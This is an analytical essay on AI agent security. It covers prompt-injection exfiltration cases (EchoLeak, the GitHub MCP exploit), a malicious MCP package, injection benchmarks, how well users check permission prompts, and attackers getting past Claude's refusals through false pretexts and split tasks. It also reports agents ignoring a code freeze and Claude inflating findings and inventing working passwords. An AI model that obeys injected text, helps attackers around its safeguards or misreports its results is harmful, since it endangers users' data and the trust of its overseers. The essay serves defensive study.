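|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The hidden text could spoil the summary, but the prices have no way out |
| Yes | No | Yes | The assistant never sees the hidden text, though it could email the wrong person by mistake |
| No | Yes | Yes | The assistant could send spam in the owner's name, but it has no prices to reveal |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The assistant could look up the prices and email them to the stranger |

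The owner might have added these three tools months apart, each for a good reason, and the last one would have looked as harmless as the other two.

A single tool often combines several parts of the trifecta. An email account has all three, since it holds private messages, receives text from strangers and sends mail. Willison also describes the ways of sending data out as almost limitless, because any tool that requests a web address can put stolen information in the request. The trifecta covers only theft, and attacks can cause other kinds of harm. In Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome, for example, one attack got the agent to delete emails, which did not require sending anything out.

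### Instructions and data in the same text

The model receives the web page's text in the same sequence as the owner's request. According to Willison, models can't reliably decide how much weight to give an instruction based on where it came from. Developers can't simply train models to ignore instructions, because models need to follow them to be useful.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats a name as a command. Language models have no such separation. A developer can label the user's text and train the model to give it priority, but this only makes the model more likely to follow that text over other text, and a well-written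 attack may still succeed.

The attacker therefore needs no access to the firm's files. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a version of the attack in which the agent reads instructions in one system, collects data from a second and sends it out through a third. The agent connects systems that the attacker could not have reached directly.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

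Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office work that answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only an organisation's own staff can use it, but anyone can email them, so the search can also return text from outsiders.

Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found a way to exploit this and named it EchoLeak. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attacker would send an email that appeared to be about an ordinary office topic, such as leave of absence. The user didn't have to open it. If the user later asked Copilot about that topic, Copilot would find the email among the relevant documents, and the model could follow the instructions in it.

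The attack sent data out through images, so it needed no tool for sending messages. Copilot's answers could include images, and a browser displays an image by requesting it from a web address, which can itself contain data. Microsoft had restricted the addresses that answers could use and had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but Aim Labs got past both. Someone listing Copilot's tools would probably not have counted image display as a way to send data out.

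Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attack could have leaked anything in the model's context. This included the chat history and any files and messages Copilot had retrieved, but not every company document at once.

Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and the timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, records no use by real attackers. Aim Labs reported the weakness in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft's June 11 advisory rated the weakness critical and required no action from customers.

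It is unclear whether customers could have protected themselves. Windows Central reports that Aim Security's co-founder blamed Copilot's default configuration for leaving most organisations exposed, which suggests that other settings might have helped. But Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. If that is right, organisations using Copilot had to rely on Microsoft to notice the combination.

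### The GitHub server

Programmers on GitHub keep each project in a repository, which stores its files and their history. Anyone can read a public repository and report a problem with it, but only people the owner has chosen can access a private one. GitHub's MCP server let an agent work in both kinds through one connection to the programmer's account.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on May 26 by a Swiss security company, showed how this connection could leak private data. The researchers set up an account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories, and posted a problem report on the game that contained injected instructions. They then asked Claude Opus 4, in the Claude desktop app, to look at the game's open reports. Claude read the private repositories and put some of their contents in a proposed change to the game, which anyone could read. The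 leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

All of this came from the demonstration account, and Invariant Labs reported no real victims. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, everything worked as designed. The agent had permission for each step, and the server carried out valid requests. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Claude's desktop application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers noted that many users choose to always allow them.

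Invariant Labs' main remedy was to limit the agent to one repository per session. Under that limit, an agent that had opened the game's reports could not have gone on to open the private projects. The limit also makes it harder to do jobs that span repositories, such as updating a private application to match a change in a public library.

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the server's tool calls in public repositories and blocking any that contained passwords or access keys. GitHub acknowledged that other kinds of data could still leak, and the scan would not have caught the salary in the demonstration. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would by default remove hidden text from proposed changes and problem reports before the model read them, which helps only when attackers hide their instructions.

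An optional "lockdown mode", announced at the same time, goes further. In public repositories, it hides from the agent any reports and comments written by people who lack permission to change the project's code. DevClass had called an earlier proposal of this kind crude because it would probably filter out many useful contributions. Public projects depend on strangers to report bugs, and an agent in lockdown mode can't read those reports.

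### When the tool itself is malicious

Microsoft and GitHub had built their products honestly, and the attacks relied on text from outsiders. The postmark-mcp package needed no injected instructions. It was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Someone had copied code from Postmark's official project and published it on NPM under the same name, without Postmark's involvement.

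According to Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could contain password resets, invoices and confidential documents.

A better model would not have helped, because the model chose the right tool and wrote the right message, and the server added the extra recipient afterwards. A permission prompt would not have helped either, because a user who approved each email would have seen only the intended recipient. Even narrow permissions would have failed, because the tool was meant to send email and the stolen copies left the same way as the genuine messages.

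This theft was real, but its scale is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth were in active use. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, called this a guess. Paubox, another vendor, puts the package's total downloads at 1,643. Some of those will have been automated or for earlier versions, so Koi's estimate is probably too high.

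The developer deleted the package from NPM after Koi made contact (The Hacker News, 2025). Copies that people had already installed remained, so Postmark advised them to uninstall the package and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. Anyone who had stayed on version 1.0.15 was safe, which is an argument for reviewing updates before installing them. However, the usual advice is to install updates promptly, because they also fix security flaws.

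### Keeping the three parts separate

Willison's advice to users is never to combine all three parts of the trifecta. The building firm's owner could remove any one of them:

- The assistant could browse without access to the contracts, but then it couldn't compare a supplier's offer with the current one.
- It could read only the firm's own documents, which would rule out web pages and most incoming email.
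- It could draft emails for the owner to send. This keeps most of the benefit, but the owner has to read each draft and can't leave the assistant to work overnight.

Some jobs need all three, such as the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0*, which involved private bank records, incoming email and a form to submit. An agent that never combined them would need a person's help to finish the claim.

Willison writes that companies quickly fixed the flaws behind almost all earlier attacks of this kind, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. A company can do this for a product it controls, but no single company can do it when users connect tools from several sources themselves.

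Developers can also separate reading from acting. Suppose the owner asks the agent to reply to a supplier with some free times on Friday. One model sees only this request and writes a fixed plan: open the supplier's latest email, find the meeting length, look up Friday's free times and send them to the supplier. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only a number of minutes. Injected text could make that number wrong, but it couldn't add a step to the plan or change the recipient.

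This design gives much stronger protection than training a model to resist malicious instructions, because ordinary software enforces the separation. But it can't handle a request such as "do whatever the supplier asks", because the steps then depend on the untrusted email. Willison also points out that such designs help developers who build a whole application, but not users who combine tools on their own.

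A less restrictive option is to check where data is going. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic check of whether the destination of a code upload or proposed change is public, private or trusted. This addresses the kind of leak Invariant Labs demonstrated, while still letting an agent work in two repositories. But the check relies on a classifier, which can be wrong.

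### How well agents resisted attacks in 2026

Agents became much harder to hijack between 2025 and 2026, though results vary with the model, the test and the number of attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by the security company Gray Swan and its partners, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules favoured attackers, who could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. But even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

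Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a different Gray Swan test using very strong attacks, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The last two rates are below the 38% and 99% that would be expected if the attempts were independent.

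Newer models did far better in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August 2026. The testers prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model and mode. In a real setting, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Agent | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
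|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Automatic checks on actions | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Automatic checks on actions | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

Both companies had by then introduced automatic checks to replace many permission prompts. OpenAI's check cut the rate of successful attacks on its model by more than two-thirds. Anthropic's made little difference because its models resisted nearly every attack without it. Claude's safety in this test therefore came mostly from its trained behaviour, and very little from limits on what the agents could reach.

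Zero successes in 720 attempts does not establish that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, a standard statistical rule would allow for a true rate of up to about 0.4%. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent. Applied to the 72 scenarios instead, the rule allows for up to about 4% of similar scenarios to be vulnerable.

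The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but a real attacker can adapt to the model in use. Anthropic's browser tests had already shown that a very low success rate can rise once testers write new attacks.

The comparison between companies also needs care. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's model did worse when it operated a browser through screenshots, but the testers used their own browser connection, without the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

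Few other published figures allow a fair comparison. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that OpenAI had given GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, while Anthropic had reported that adaptive attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time before safeguards. The two figures measure different things, and Google and Meta included no figure in their models' safety documents.

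Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that automatic checks were better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted more independent confirmation that they stop prompt injection. Willison doubted that any such check could catch a software package whose routine-looking setup instructions lead the agent to install a second, malicious package, since each step would look like part of the requested job. Willison still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm if an attack succeeded.

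### Knowing what a combination permits

To follow that advice, users have to recognise a dangerous combination, and checking servers one by one is a poor way to find it. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested what the tools on 1,360 MCP servers could do. About 130 servers could take in outside content, about 155 could reach private data, and about 95 could send data out. Only two could do all three, but there are nearly two million ways to choose one server of each kind, and any one of those sets completes the trifecta.

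The researchers built ten sets of tools, mostly from popular servers, and tried to steal data through each set ten times, with the application set to run tool calls automatically. Nine sets leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The one set that never leaked data had tools for web pages, work plans and music collections, which were so unrelated that the model didn't link them.

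The choice of model made a large difference. In further tests that used a common set of attacks across five applications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most attempts. A user can often switch models from a menu without changing the list of connected tools.

The access argument's second condition, that people know what their grants permit in combination, is therefore very hard to meet. Copilot users would have had to know that displaying an image could send data out, which Microsoft knew and still failed to prevent. GitHub users could have known that one login covered their public and private projects, but they would also have had to recognize that a stranger's bug report could contain commands for their agent. Even a complete list of permissions would not have helped postmark-mcp users unless they also read the code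 of each new version.

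## Whether people check what they approve: the Claude Code evidence

A user who can't foresee what a combination of tools permits may still stop a harmful action when the agent asks for approval. The third condition of the access argument is that someone checks the consequential actions. Most published evidence on whether people do this is about Claude Code. Anthropic has reported how often Claude Code users approve requests and has tested whether people notice a dangerous one.

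### Approval modes

Claude Code lets users choose how often it asks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings.

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in its working folders |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands, such as moving and copying |
| Plan | Read files and run some commands while it prepares a plan |
| Automatic | Everything, subject to an automated check |
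| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, with no check |

Users can add standing rules to any of these modes, often from a permission prompt. When Claude tries to run a project's tests in manual mode, the prompt shows the command, `npm test`, and the user can approve it once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The last choice saves a rule that allows every command beginning with `npm test`, in current and later sessions on the project. Users can also write their own rules to allow a command, block it or require a prompt every time. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text, so allowing `git log *` lets Claude look through a project's history, while allowing `git *` also lets it run the Git commands that discard work.

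Anthropic points out that ordinary software enforces these rules, whereas the freeze that Replit's agent ignored was only an instruction to the model. A rule that blocks a command applies even in bypass mode. But a rule matches the text of a command, so an agent can often get around it by starting the same program another way. Anthropic therefore recommends a sandbox for any limit that must always be enforced.

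### Why a rule for Python allows everything

A user who is tired of approving the same test script might add the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any command that starts with "python" without asking. The `python` command runs whatever Python program it is given, including one the agent has just written, so the rule permits anything the agent could do from the command line.

This can cause an accident even when the agent doesn't misbehave. Suppose the agent writes a script to delete the test orders in an online shop, but the script's settings file points to the live database. The Python rule lets the script run at once, although the user never gave permission to delete any orders. If every command needed manual approval, the user would at least see a prompt first.

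Approving one script at a time doesn't fully solve the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. It notes that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 reports, and 80 reports involved users who had let the agent act without prompts. These counts don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because nobody knows how many users let agents act without prompts and lost nothing.

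Rules of this kind are common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some commands by June 2026. It says 5% allow any command and another 43% have a rule for Python or a similar language, which it calls essentially equivalent. These figures seem more likely to be shares of all active users, in which case nearly half had given Claude permission to run anything. Anthropic's wording could also mean shares of the users with rules, which would make it about a quarter of active users. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in bypass mode.

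### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how people's supervision of Claude Code changed as they used it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

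Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the data can't rule out other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

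### How many actions were irreversible

The same study looked at 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, the service that other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

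That 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. Anthropic didn't publish how often people were involved in these irreversible calls. If they were involved as often as in the rest, about 2,200 went ahead with nobody involved. The true number could be much lower, because developers have good reason to require approval for these actions. The calls were only a sample of one company's traffic, so agents must have taken far more irreversible actions in total.

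The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, those showing no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes classified a person as involved when none was. For example, if an agent was only sorting customer messages, Claude could mistake a message for supervision. But a company might also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Some of the riskiest calls appeared to be security tests that put no real data at risk.

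People were involved less often in harder tasks. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, but longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake that nobody notices.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

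Human approval helps only if people sometimes refuse. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had earlier reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore compares how users respond to commands with how they respond to plans, the outlines Claude presents before starting a larger piece of work. Users reject 39% of plans, and Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

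The comparison is suggestive, but a programmer may reject a plan for reasons that have nothing to do with danger, such as the wrong choice of library or more changes than they wanted. A plan is also easier to judge, since it describes the work in ordinary language and arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. The 39% shows that users engage with what Claude proposes when they understand it and have an opinion about it, but not that they would notice a harmful step.

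Software workers give mixed accounts of how carefully they check what they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose several answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

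### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

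The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check, which blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected. By subtraction, the check blocked 137 commands that testers also rejected.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
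| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers rejected about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the missed commands. A person who approves most requests is therefore a weak backup for an automated check, even though the two work very differently. Perhaps the commands that got past the check also looked more innocent to people.

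Fatigue explains only part of the failure. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so repeated requests made them less careful. But even early on, they approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts would help, but it wouldn't be enough if people don't understand the commands or don't expect one of them to be dangerous.

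### How far the experiment applies to real work

The testers weren't working on their own code, and a command that deleted everything in the test environment wouldn't have harmed them. Someone whose own company's database is at risk would probably read more carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, and 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual, but probably not enough to make up for having nothing at stake. The 13.6% is better treated as a sign that people may approve commands out of habit than as an estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

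Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the post that announced the automated check as the new default. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it reports in the same post that team and enterprise customers who use automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. It also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It does say that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one block, so the check lets most work through there.

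Willison objects that the check still allows 11% of the dangerous commands. In the experiment, 116 such commands would have run in automatic mode without anyone seeing a prompt. The check caught a smaller share in other tests than Anthropic's 89%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic test in which the check missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, and outside testing that found much higher miss rates.

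Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is closer to real use than the experiment, but users chose their own modes. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is more likely to be serious, and that could explain some of the difference.

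The experiment doesn't show that people are incapable of checking an agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 60% of these seven.

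That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, though the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and each specified the recipient, the data or the amount of money involved. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless or even helpful, and most people who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. Plain descriptions and a small number of prompts probably help people judge what they approve. But a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and many of them are hard to describe in one sentence.

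Standing rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than asking every time. Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 81% of their rules were "ask". When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. It still suggests that people who can set permissions in advance will often put off the decision and then approve the action when asked.

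### Watching and interrupting instead of approving

If step-by-step approval works this badly, experienced users may be right to abandon it. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It warns regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, which would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

Independent evidence supports at least the description of how people work with agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52.3% said they check the result afterwards and 50.5% said they set limits in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing, but it relies on Anthropic's February figures and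 so adds no separate evidence.

Watching the agent work also has an advantage over approving single commands. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. An email attachment looks ordinary unless the user knows that the agent took the file from a confidential folder earlier. Someone who has followed the whole task, or read a plan for it, is more likely to notice the connection than someone who sees only the final request.

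But interrupting prevents harm only if the person notices in time. A command can delete a database in seconds, and Summer Yue had to run to another computer to stop the agent that was emptying her inbox. There is little sign in Anthropic's data that people interrupt mostly to prevent harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The 9% interruption rate shows that many users pay attention to the work, but not that they would recognise a dangerous action and stop it.

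People also may not exercise independent judgement over the larger decisions they keep for themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 specialists in causal analysis worked through a dataset with an AI coding agent. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

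Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the agent's arbitrary preference settled most of the analysis, yet more than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were reasonable and it argued honestly, and the participants might well have resisted a bad option. But a user who reviews plans instead of commands may be deferring in much the same way, even if they reject 39% of the plans.

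### The change of default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual paid plans and its Team plan, except for users who had already chosen another mode. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. By December, according to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code started in automatic mode on every plan, in both the command line and a widely used code editor. Unless a user or administrator chooses otherwise, an automated check now decides whether most consequential actions go ahead.

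On the available evidence, this is probably safer than what most users were doing before, since many had already turned the prompts off or made rules that allowed everything. But it weakens the access argument, because the default check is a model's judgement. Users can still set limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a sandbox, narrow credentials and rules that block particular commands, but they have to set up most of these themselves.

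Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is reasonable if such reviews are rare and the person knows the system well. Someone who has spent the day approving routine commands is less likely to notice a high-stakes one.

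## Attackers who supplied the tools: the espionage campaign of September 2025

The fourth condition of the access argument is that the person who grants access means no harm. The programmers who approved Claude Code's commands by habit met this condition, since they did not want to damage their own projects. In September 2025, Anthropic found people using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies, with tools they had connected for that purpose.

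### What the attackers connected

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them.

The group had built a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, that assigned tasks to many copies of Claude Code. MCP servers connected those copies to a browser, to programs for analysing and testing code, and to a command line on machines set up for security testing. Most of the security tools were open-source programs that companies also use to test their own defences. The custom work went mainly into connecting these tools, and MCP reduced that work, as it does for other developers.

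Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and only their own framework contained the whole plan. Narayanan and Kapoor had described the same arrangement in their example of a phishing campaign.

The campaign was a case of misuse, in which people chose the purpose and the targets and the model worked under a false description of the job. It therefore shows what an agent can do with tools, but not what a model would do unprompted. Evidence about models acting outside their instructions comes from security tests in 2026.

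### Who made the decisions

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. They chose the target, approved the move from studying a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take.

In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, and the person worked for five to 20 minutes. In both examples, the person worked roughly one minute for every 20 to 30 minutes that Claude did.

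The attackers followed good practice for supervising an agent by having a person approve consequential actions, as Shavit and colleagues recommend. They also knew what they had connected to the agent, and Anthropic describes no case in which Claude went beyond what they had authorised. People granted the agent's access throughout, but organisations still lost data because those people wanted to steal it.

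The access argument depends on people basing an agent's permissions on what they are willing to lose. In this campaign, the attackers set the agent's permissions, and they had little to lose. The victims could restrict access only to their own systems, and the attackers used the agent to get around those restrictions.

### One operator and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes an earlier case in which a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data for extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' files with ransomware. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally went higher.

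The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that included preferred methods and a false claim to be an authorised security tester. Claude still made many of the choices. It helped decide which data to take, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

In August Anthropic wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions" in this case. In November, to show what was new about the espionage campaign, it wrote that humans in the same case were "very much still in the loop". Both descriptions can be true if an operator gives directions all day and leaves the details to the model. But the change of emphasis is a reason to be cautious about any single figure for how much of an attack an AI carried out.

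The spies gave their AI more autonomy than the extortionist did, but they may have harmed fewer organisations. The choice of targets probably explains this. The extortionist scanned the internet for vulnerable systems and attacked the ones that turned up, whereas the spies wanted particular organisations, many of which were presumably better defended.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the November report. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as web addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and existing products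 could detect them. The Stack noted that Anthropic had listed several categories of tools but named no specific tool.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but shared some of these concerns. Easterly wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the results were.

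Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. That answers the complaint that defenders got nothing useful, but it doesn't help anyone outside those agreements check Anthropic's account, which rests on records only Anthropic holds.

Klein acknowledged that people had built the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system, and that a person had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude could test them. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic," Klein told CyberScoop. The estimate of 80 to 90% covers the work of carrying out the attacks, so it apparently leaves out building the framework.

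Academics disagreed about how much this mattered. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and thought existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but found it alarming that an AI had largely coordinated them. The day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected Claude's peak activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

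Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did have a policy interest in the case, and later cited it in Congress as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. LeCun also had an interest, because he worked for a competitor that had released open models.

The exact percentage matters little to the access argument. If Claude did half the work, people did the rest and are even more clearly responsible for the agent's access. Mitrokotsa's point about scripts matters more, because if ordinary automation would have worked as well, connecting a model added little to the harm. Anthropic estimates that without Claude the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people, but it hasn't published its evidence. No one has publicly answered Easterly's questions.

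### Passwords that didn't work

Claude often overstated its findings, claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which slowed them down, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, but Anthropic doesn't say how many failed because of Claude's errors and how many because of the targets' defences.

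Protection that comes from a model's lack of ability lasts only until the attackers get a better model. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation that Google's analysts believe ran without human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google announced this on November 16, 2026, a year and three days after Anthropic published its report.

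Errors still hold many attackers back. In October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Within days, hundreds of supposed attack programs for those flaws appeared. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

### Closing the accounts

The attackers decided what Claude could reach, but Claude ran on a service that Anthropic controlled, and Anthropic could refuse to run it for them. Closing an account removes everything the agent can do for that user at once, whatever tools the user has supplied. It also works however the job is presented to the model, so it doesn't depend on the trained refusal that the attackers had got around.

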